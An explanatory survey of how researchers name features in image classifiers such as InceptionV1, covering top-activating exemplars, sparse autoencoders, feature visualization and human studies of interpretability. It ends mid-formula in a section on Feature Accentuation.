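# Naming the features of vision and other non-text models: example images, captioners and language-model explainers

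## What does it mean to name a feature of a network that never saw text?

An image classifier computes a long series of intermediate numbers to turn a photograph into a label. Its designers decide how many there are and how they connect, but training determines what each one responds to, and no record of that exists. One number may rise when the picture contains a curve, another when it contains a dog's head. To name a feature is to describe in words the property of the picture that makes such a number rise. Part of the motive is practical, since vision models are now used in clinical decision support and autonomous driving. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that users in these settings often need to understand what a model is responding to.

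InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also called GoogLeNet, is a convenient example. It has about 10,000 neurons and learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, into 1,000 categories. It never processed any text. Each category is a position in its list of outputs, and people labeled those positions with names such as "Labrador retriever".

### Units, channels and directions

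*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the activity in one layer of this network as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, which is a detector that the network applies at every position. The numbers for a single channel form a flat grid called an activation map, which researchers often lay over the photograph as a heatmap. Each position also has a column of numbers, one per channel, and the layer's activation space is the set of all possible columns.

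A direction in that space assigns a weight to each channel. Suppose a layer has only three channels, and their values at some position are 2, 0 and 1. A direction with the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 then has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 at that position. The same weighted sum can be computed at every other position, so a direction has an activation map just as a channel does.

For naming, the difference hardly matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number, whether it is a neuron, a channel or a direction. That number is the unit's activation, and the property of the input that drives it is the feature. Much of the literature also calls the unit a "feature", but it is useful to distinguish the two because there may be no word for a unit's feature, even though the unit certainly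 exists.

Some units are easy to name. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and came to believe that the typical one is understandable. Their main example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations.

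### Units that respond to several things

Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. One in a later layer, 4e:55, activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether the three shared some subtle property but rejected the idea, because images synthesized to excite the neuron contained recognizable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

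Their explanation, superposition, came from following a car detector through the network. In one layer, a neuron responds to wheels low in its field of view with windows above them. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across several neurons that otherwise respond mostly to dogs, and no neuron responds only to cars. Later layers can still tell the two signals apart as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, so the network needs fewer neurons. A layer can represent many features this way because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

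If features lie along directions that match no single neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, shallow network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the result as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the column of activations at one position, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x. There are several ways to compute the amounts. In the version that Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the SAE multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one candidate number for each of 8,192 directions. It keeps the few largest and sets the rest to zero. Then it adds up the surviving directions, each scaled by its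 number, and training adjusts the weights until the sum comes close to x. Colin and colleagues, who use the same design on six vision models, let 38 directions stay active at each patch of the image, out of 7,680 in all but the smallest model. Every one of the 7,680 is a unit in want of a name.

Gorton applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split this neuron mainly into three directions, one detector for each curve and a leftover detector for both. When Gorton trained further SAEs with a heavier penalty on activity, the leftover shrank and the single-curve detectors grew. So the features available to name depend partly on a setting the researcher picks. The SAEs also found curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron covers.

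In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people behind the superposition account, turned against it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* calls superposition the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and blames faults in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. The essay reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata also gives the cat-and-car neuron a new name, arguing that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces excite the neuron too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A companion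 study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons in language models are predictable and can be described concisely, but this does not settle the matter for image networks.

The question is whether to name the network's own neurons or the directions of an SAE, and in either case someone has to come up with the names.

### Why a picture is harder to read than a passage

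Features are easier to name in a language model because the evidence and the description are both text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record a unit's activations. They then give mainly the passages with the highest activations to another language model, the explainer, which writes a description. Anyone who doubts the description can check it by reading the passages.

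The features of an image network have to be named from pictures alone. Each exemplar, a real image or patch that strongly excites a unit, has a color, a texture, some shapes, and usually an object and a place in a scene. The label has to pick out whichever of these the activation depends on. Ferrando and colleagues showed a language model the top exemplars for a unit in the image-processing part of a multimodal model, and it described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. They then replaced the photographs with a blank white image and added the unit's direction to its activations. This time the language model described a dense tangle of thin branches with small dark berries. Birds sit on branches, so the photographs had contained both, and the first description had focused on the bird, which most people would mention first. When Ferrando and colleagues inspected such disagreements by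 hand, they found that the blank-image method often correctly identified the background where the exemplars had led to a description of an animal.

Olah and colleagues note that people often lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. The two could have nearly the same example images and still deserve different names.

Even a well-chosen word leaves out some of what a feature detects. InceptionV1 has several detectors for floppy ears, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. For this reason, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls naming a unit with a word lossy. Some features may have no suitable word at all.

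Including text in the training data does not remove the difficulty either. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with sentences, but the part of each model that processes images receives only pixels. Colin and colleagues showed people exemplars, heatmaps and a synthesized image for units from six vision models and asked for a short description of each unit. They then measured how similar independent descriptions of the same unit were, with identical wording scoring 1. The median was 0.440 for CLIP and 0.443 for SigLIP, compared with 0.519 for a model of the same size trained on plain category labels. In a separate task, participants clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the unit to activate. People can predict where a unit will activate even when they don't describe it similarly, although the two measures were mostly correlated across the six models.

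### A label as a prediction

Neuron 4e:55 has an older label, "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts", and a newer one, "pointed shapes". Looking longer at the cats and cars won't show which is right, but other images can help because the labels predict different responses to them. A fox's face should activate the neuron only if the newer label is right, and Cammarata reports that it does. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate the neuron, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. The older label doesn't easily explain the response to pool tables, though anyone who prefers the newer one must still account for the cat legs.

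Oikarinen and colleagues define a label as an approximation, in words a person can understand, of the function from the input to the unit's activation. A label is therefore a hypothesis about which inputs will excite the unit and which will not. People tend to neglect the second part because exemplars never test it. For example, "physical object" fits every exemplar of 4e:55, but it is useless as a label because it also fits many inputs that don't excite the unit.

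To collect evidence or check a label, researchers record a unit's activations on a set of inputs called the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues compare a unit with a label using two lists. The first, aₖ, holds the activation of unit k on each image in the dataset. The second, cₜ, holds a value for whether, or how probably, each image contains what label t describes. If the label is good, the second list tracks the first, but several ways of scoring the match work badly.

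Making the first list already involves choices. An image unit produces a whole map of activations, which has to be reduced to one number before the images can be ranked. Ferrando and colleagues take the average over all positions. A small object that activates the unit strongly in one spot can then rank below a texture that activates it mildly everywhere, whereas taking the maximum would favor the small object. The choice of images matters at least as much. Without foxes, flames or pool tables, the probing dataset might not have distinguished between the two labels for 4e:55. As a warning, Oikarinen and colleagues recall that neurons in BERT, an early language model, looked interpretable on one dataset but seemed to do something completely different on another. They also insist on testing a label with different images from those that suggested it, since otherwise the label can succeed by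 describing details those images happen to share.

### What excites a unit and what the unit does

A label in this sense covers only half of a unit's role. Oikarinen and colleagues split the network in two at the unit's layer. The first part computes the unit's activation from the input, and an input-side explanation describes this part. The second part computes the output from all the activations in that layer, and an output-side explanation describes how the output changes when the unit's activation changes. In InceptionV1, "floppy ear" is an input-side name, and "raises the score for Labrador retriever" would be an output-side one.

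What activates a unit can differ greatly from what the unit does to the output, and the clearest cases come from language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model's output shifts toward war. Together, these facts point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that adds the word "John" to the output both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates that neuron does not mention John. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found the difference more generally. In their tests, descriptions based on the passages that activate a unit were better at predicting what activates it,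 descriptions based on its outputs were better at predicting its effects, and the gaps were often large.

Most published labels are input-side, meaning they describe what activates a unit. Even a correct one is not enough to predict the effect of switching the unit off. In the bird-and-branches case, Ferrando and colleagues want to know what activates the unit, but they use steering (adding a direction by hand), which shows how the unit affects later computation. Their inference holds only where the two agree, so they test the resulting labels on images.

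### Evidence, words, test

Most naming methods collect evidence about the unit, turn it into words, and test the words on fresh inputs. The exemplar method that Ferrando and colleagues use for comparison ranks photographs by the unit's average activation and gives the top five to a multimodal language model, which writes a description. In one of their tests, the researchers use an image generator to make new pictures from the description and check whether these activate the unit more than randomly chosen photographs do.

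Words first enter at the second step, when a person or model writes the label. Before that there are only pixels and activations, so the vocabulary comes entirely from the writer. Writers have little to warn them when a label is wrong. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues were most confident about the units of the model DINOv2, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, but agreed with one another least about those same units. In methods that compare a unit with labeled images, the vocabulary comes with the probing dataset at step one, because people labeled the images before anyone recorded the unit. These methods can only choose from that vocabulary.

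Testing a label requires translating it back into pictures. Someone has to decide which new images the label describes, by asking people, running a model that marks the matching regions, or generating images from the label. If the unit doesn't respond to a generated image, the label may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the wrong thing, such as the wrong kind of branch.

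## What do the images that activate a unit most strongly show, and what do they hide?

Most labels for image units start from exemplars. Collecting them takes four steps:

1. Run every image in the probing dataset through the network and record the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Reduce each map to a single number.
3. Sort the images by that number.
4. Take the first few, crop or mask them so that only the region with high activation remains, and lay them side by side.

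Each step leaves some choice to the researcher, and different choices can give the same unit different exemplars.

### Choices that change the exemplars

Many researchers reduce the map to its average, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) do in *CoSy*, a framework for testing labels with generated images. On a map with 7 by 7 positions, a small object that produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere has an average of about 0.2, so it ranks below a faint texture that produces 1 everywhere. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, instead ranks every location in every image in a single list. The same photograph can then appear several times, each time for a different region.

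The number of images shown also matters, as does whether they include images that activate the unit weakly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two new photographs would strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1. Participants chose correctly 73 percent of the time after seeing one strongly activating image, and 91 percent after seeing nine of them along with nine of the images that activate the unit least. Guessing would give 50 percent. Three participants said afterward that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

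Cropping works best when a unit activates most strongly at the part of the image that caused the activation. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, the activation at a position depends on an area of the image around that position. A vision transformer, the design of many CLIP image encoders, cuts the image into patches and mixes information among all of them, so the activation at one patch can depend on distant parts of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found an SAE direction in CLIP whose highest activation fell on a patch of floor. A crop around that peak would have shown bare floor, but they traced the activation back to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The direction, which they call "Despair", activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

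Han and colleagues checked the tracing by pasting patches of the original image onto a blank one. The patches their tracing ranked highest restored the activation better than the patches where the activation was highest. They then inspected the first 100 directions in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the peak and its cause were rare in early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 percent. That figure depends on their own judgment of a small sample, but it suggests that cropping is safe for most directions and misleading for some, and that one can't tell which from the crops alone.

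### Fifteen images out of two thousand

Even perfectly cropped exemplars show only a tiny fraction of the images that activate a unit. Suppose the unit is active on 2,000 of the 50,000 images in the probing dataset. A labeler who looks at the top 15 sees 0.75 percent of those 2,000. If the 200 strongest images show snow and the other 1,800 show dogs, all 15 exemplars show snow. The labeler writes "snow" and has no reason to doubt it, because the exemplars all agree, but the label is wrong for 90 percent of the images that activate the unit.

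Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a real neuron much like this one, neuron 136 in the last block of the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. They divided its activations into eight equal ranges, from zero to the maximum, and checked which kinds of image fell into each. Snowmobiles, skis and sleds filled the top ranges, and dogs filled the lower ones. The earlier labeling methods they compared identified only snow.

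Oikarinen and Weng tested whether weak activations are noise that the rest of the network does not use. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the highest-ranked images.

| Images counted, from the strongest down | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
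|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

Each of the 15 strongest images has more than eight times the effect of an average image, but there are too few of them to add up to much. One weakness of the measure is that it sums the size of every change regardless of direction, so thousands of tiny changes count. It shows that the network uses the weaker activations, but not whether they have a meaning that anyone could name.

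Weaker activations can also help separate an object from its surroundings. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe a neuron whose exemplars all show planes in the sky, which poses the same difficulty as the bird and the branches. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents images generated to activate one feature to different degrees. The images with the strongest activations all had a prominent tennis ball in varied surroundings, while those with the weakest often had no ball, only green court-like surfaces and painted lines. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would have labelled the feature "tennis ball" and missed the court. This is a single example with synthetic images, so it is weak evidence of how common such shifts are.

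There is also evidence that the highest activations are the most informative. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) starts from concepts that people have already marked in images and text, and measures how strongly each patch or word activates a model's direction for each concept. Many patches and words that belonged to a concept scored no higher than ones that didn't, and the highest activations were the reliable sign of the concept. This is a good reason to start with the strongest images when labeling a unit, but less reason to stop there, because someone naming an unknown unit doesn't know in advance how many concepts to look for.

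### How well people understand a unit from its exemplars

If exemplars reveal what a unit does, people who have studied them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the same two-photograph task as Borowski and colleagues. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

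Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then.

A harder version of the task produced the more important result for naming. In the standard version, the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range, as the exemplars did. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the exemplars but drew the new photographs from less extreme positions, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, even though an image at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99 percent of the dataset does. Accuracy fell again at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the standard version were not reliably easy in the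 harder one.

The drop might be unfair to the participants if the strongest images formed a separate cluster with its own meaning. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. This makes a separate cluster less likely, but the subject can still change along a smooth curve, as in the shift from snow to dogs. Either way, what people learned from the top images did not apply far down the activation range.

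Tests with people are expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating exemplars E⁺, the weakly activating ones E⁻, and the two new photographs q⁺ and q⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of exemplars. The probability of a correct choice is then

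p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of the human results. The first difference says how much better q⁺ matches the strong exemplars than the weak ones, and the second says the same for q⁻. The average of p over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow. It also predicted how well people would do on untested units. The researchers picked the highest- and lowest-scoring of these from two models, and 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

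The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. The 2023 study had found no clear link between a model's accuracy and how well people understood its units from photographs, but in this larger sample the more accurate classifiers scored lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between models came from a group of nearly unreadable units. Within one training run, the score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns detectors for colors and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. A first comparison of SAE directions with the original neurons found no systematic advantage for either.

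More recently, Colin and colleagues have questioned whether neurons are the right units for comparing models. They point to evidence that superposition affects some models more than others, so comparing neurons can hide real differences between models.

The machine score also has the same limits as the task. In its usual form, it measures whether a unit's most extreme images look alike, without using any label. Neuron 136 would probably score well, since the images that activate it most strongly all show snow.

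### The same unit on another dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neurons in that language model can seem to change meaning depending on the dataset used to probe them. They looked up the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in the model's last layer. The top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, asked what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Each set looked like solid evidence for a label, but the three labels were different.

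The researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions, which there is no reason to think are meaningful. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

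Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how sentences are arranged in the activation space. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near one another and similar. This closeness alone can make the top examples look consistent.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labeled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. It used Network Dissection, which picks the annotated concept whose outlines best overlap the neuron's strongest activations. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels from the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labeled "washer" and then "bicycle".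 Some of the rest received labels that differed only in detail, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

The neuron could be labeled "pool table" using one dataset and "horse" using the other because it is polysemantic and responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation, but the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's cutoff on the other. The winning labels were also weak matches, with an overlap of 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.171 for "horse", where 1 would be perfect. The datasets also differ in what they contain and in which concepts people annotated. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the available words and not from the images.

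Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, while Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend one that resembles the network's training data. Using one such dataset makes sense for learning what a unit does on images like those the network was trained on, but agreement across several datasets is better evidence of how the unit will respond to unfamiliar images.

### Looking below the top

One remedy is to divide the unit's whole active range into bands and show some images from each. This works better than random sampling. In the example with 50,000 images, 15 random ones would include, on average, fewer than one that activates the unit. La Rosa and colleagues sort a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters and find a separate label for each. The result is more complete but harder to read, and Oikarinen and Weng object that it can involve 15 concepts for a single neuron.

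Their own alternative is a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to the neuron's activations on the full range of images. For neuron 136 it begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They tested such sums on the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, using images not used in the fitting. The predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method they tried, though a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation. *DUNE* uses a simpler method. It lengthens the list of top locations to include weaker activations, and possibly more concepts, and then sorts the locations into groups.

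Checking a label also requires a wider sample than the strongest images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that most human studies test only whether a label fits the strongest images, a test that "snow" would pass for neuron 136. Having people check every image in the dataset would cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead favor images likely to be informative, based on the neuron's activation and an image-text model's estimate of whether the concept is present. They then weight the answers to correct for the uneven selection. This method cuts the number of images people must check by a factor of about 30.

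Contrasting images help narrow labels that are too broad, and Borowski and colleagues found that adding the weakest images tended to improve people's predictions. But images from the bottom of the ranking can be too easy to tell apart from the strongest ones. For a unit whose strongest images show ski slopes, a photograph of a kitchen rules out little because it differs from a ski slope in almost every respect. A snowy field that does not activate the unit would be far more useful because it would show that snow alone is not enough, but the probing dataset has to contain such an image.

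## What does an image synthesized to excite a unit show?

Exemplars are limited to images someone has already collected. Feature visualization removes that limit by creating a new image. A program starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the unit's activation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea. They saw that exemplars leave open how many to keep and which part of each one matters, and proposed making an image instead. This takes four steps:

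1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the activation, then return to step 2.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to keep its norm (the overall magnitude of its pixel values) constant, since otherwise the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. Nine random starting images mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a unit in a deep network could easily peak at many unrelated images.

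### Why the picture is noise without restrictions

On a large image classifier, these four steps produce something close to static. In *Feature Visualization*, the article that popularized the method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show images full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. They don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The objective also doesn't favor images that look like photographs.

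Later versions therefore add restrictions, called regularizers. A general form of the objective is

x* = arg maxₓ { E_τ[a(τ(x))] − λR(x) }

where x is the image, a is the unit's activation, τ is a small random transformation such as a shift, and E_τ is the average over such transformations. R(x) is a penalty for images that look implausible, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty usually targets fine detail. One version, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It penalizes a speckled image more than a smooth one, but it also penalizes real edges.

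The transformations remove patterns that activate the unit only when their pixels line up exactly with the network's grid. Before each step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again. A curve or an eye still activates the unit after these changes, but a fine checkerboard is much less likely to.

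Any image is a sum of broad and fine waves. They also have the program adjust these waves instead of the pixels, on a scale that gives broad and fine waves equal energy. Fine detail can still appear, but it builds up more slowly. With all of these techniques combined, they run 2,560 steps per image.

The restrictions make the picture readable but lower the activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured this on the class outputs of a vision transformer. Images made with the standard transformations reached an average activation of 3.22, compared with 12.4 for images made without them. The published picture is therefore the best one found under the researchers' assumptions about what images should look like, and other images excite the unit more.

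### Causes and co-occurrences

The main argument for synthesizing images is that it can separate what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside the cause. For the neuron whose exemplars all show planes in the sky, a synthesized image with wings and no sky would support the label "plane", because the optimizer should add sky only if sky raises the activation.

A single synthesized image can still suggest the wrong label. For neuron 143 in one of InceptionV1's middle layers, *Feature Visualization* shows an image with two eyes and downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that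 the neuron responds to this texture, and one showed a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

The added term can put stray eyes or other unrelated details into a picture, because it pushes the images to differ. Optimization also usually shows only what activates a unit most. For neuron 136 in ResNet-50, it would presumably produce skis and snowmobiles and leave out the dogs that activate the neuron more weakly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that photographs are better for this purpose, because a researcher can look at the whole range of activations.

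### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

Borowski and colleagues designed their two-photograph task to test synthesized images, and included exemplar photographs as a simple baseline. The ten participants in the first experiment picked the strongly activating photograph 82 percent of the time after seeing synthesized images and 92 percent after seeing exemplars. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were also more confident with exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

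The accuracies of 73 percent with one exemplar and 91 percent with the full set come from a second experiment, which had 23 participants. Synthesized images gave 65 and 72 percent, respectively, in the same experiment. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. In the first experiment, it also mattered little whether the units were chosen at random or for being easy to interpret.

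The exemplars arguably had an unfair advantage, because the new images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't really test the claim about causes, because someone who has seen nine planes in the sky can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the plane or the sky.

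In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. For example, if the photograph shows a plane in the sky, a person who knows that the unit responds to the plane and not the sky should choose the copy with the plane still visible.

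The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials. Each person saw one kind of reference image, or none:

| What participants saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | about 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other combinations | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |

Even without reference images, people did better than chance, probably because covering the main object often lowers the activation. Always choosing the copy with the main object more visible scored 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The test is coarse, since a large square can't cover an eye without also covering some of the face around it, and a finer test might still find an advantage. So far, there is no evidence that people learn more about causes from synthesized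 images than from exemplars.

Both experiments used InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. On newer and deeper networks, that method often fails completely because fine noise survives the transformations the program applies. Fel and colleagues developed MACO to address this problem. An image is made up of waves, each with a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so fixing the magnitudes prevents them from dominating the image. The phases carry most of the information people use to recognize objects.

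Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covered-square task. In a pilot, the less harmful square often landed on the background, and people who saw no reference images were right 83 percent of the time, so the team had to change the task. In the final version, that square covered another object or another part of the same object. The team recruited 191 people for this version and excluded 17 who had performed significantly below chance.

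The participants saw MACO images, MACO images with unimportant regions faded out, images made with the 2017 method, or no images. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with the two kinds of MACO image as with no images. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant improvement over no images. This is good evidence that MACO is better than the older method on these three networks, but no group saw exemplars, so we don't know whether MACO images would have helped more than exemplars. All the units were class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", which may be easier to understand than units in the middle of a network.

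### How the network processes a synthesized image

A synthesized image could also mislead by activating the unit in an unusual way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in the class outputs of InceptionV1. If an image made to excite the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

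In each layer, they measured how strongly the activations for a synthesized image correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized images scored close to 0, so a synthesized cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

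Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a picture of a cat can have unusual colors and edges. The mismatch is more worrying in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the check covers only one visualization method and the last layer of one network. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that passing it would not prove a method trustworthy.

They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its synthesized images mislead while its behavior on photographs stays almost unchanged.

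Their theoretical result is about what such images could guarantee even if the optimization worked perfectly. Suppose it finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. Someone then has to predict the activation for a new image using only those two images and their values.

An example with only two pixels shows the difficulty. Let p and q be their brightness, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

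f = 0.9p + 0.1q

g = 0.1p + 0.9q

The units f and g have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their first theorem covers any rule for predicting a unit's activations from the two images and their activations. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong, on some image, by at least half the distance between the lowest and highest activation. Always guessing the midpoint has a worst-case error no larger than this. The result holds even if the person making the predictions knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. A second theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a correct answer even about which of the two extremes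 a new image's activation is closer to. Guarantees require much stronger assumptions, for instance that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input. For the easier question about the extremes, one such assumption is that the activation can change only very slowly as the image changes.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that predictions are usually wrong. The 82 percent accuracy in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that the pictures carry information about real units. A similar argument applies to exemplars, since an unrestricted function could do anything on images nobody has tried. Neither kind of image can confirm a label without further tests.

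### Replies from the method's defenders

Researchers on both sides agree on much of this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never be fully satisfactory on its own, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is still useful. They recommend using it to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it, and always alongside images from a dataset.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead tries to fix the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. The optimization starts from a photograph, x₀, and maximizes

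a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

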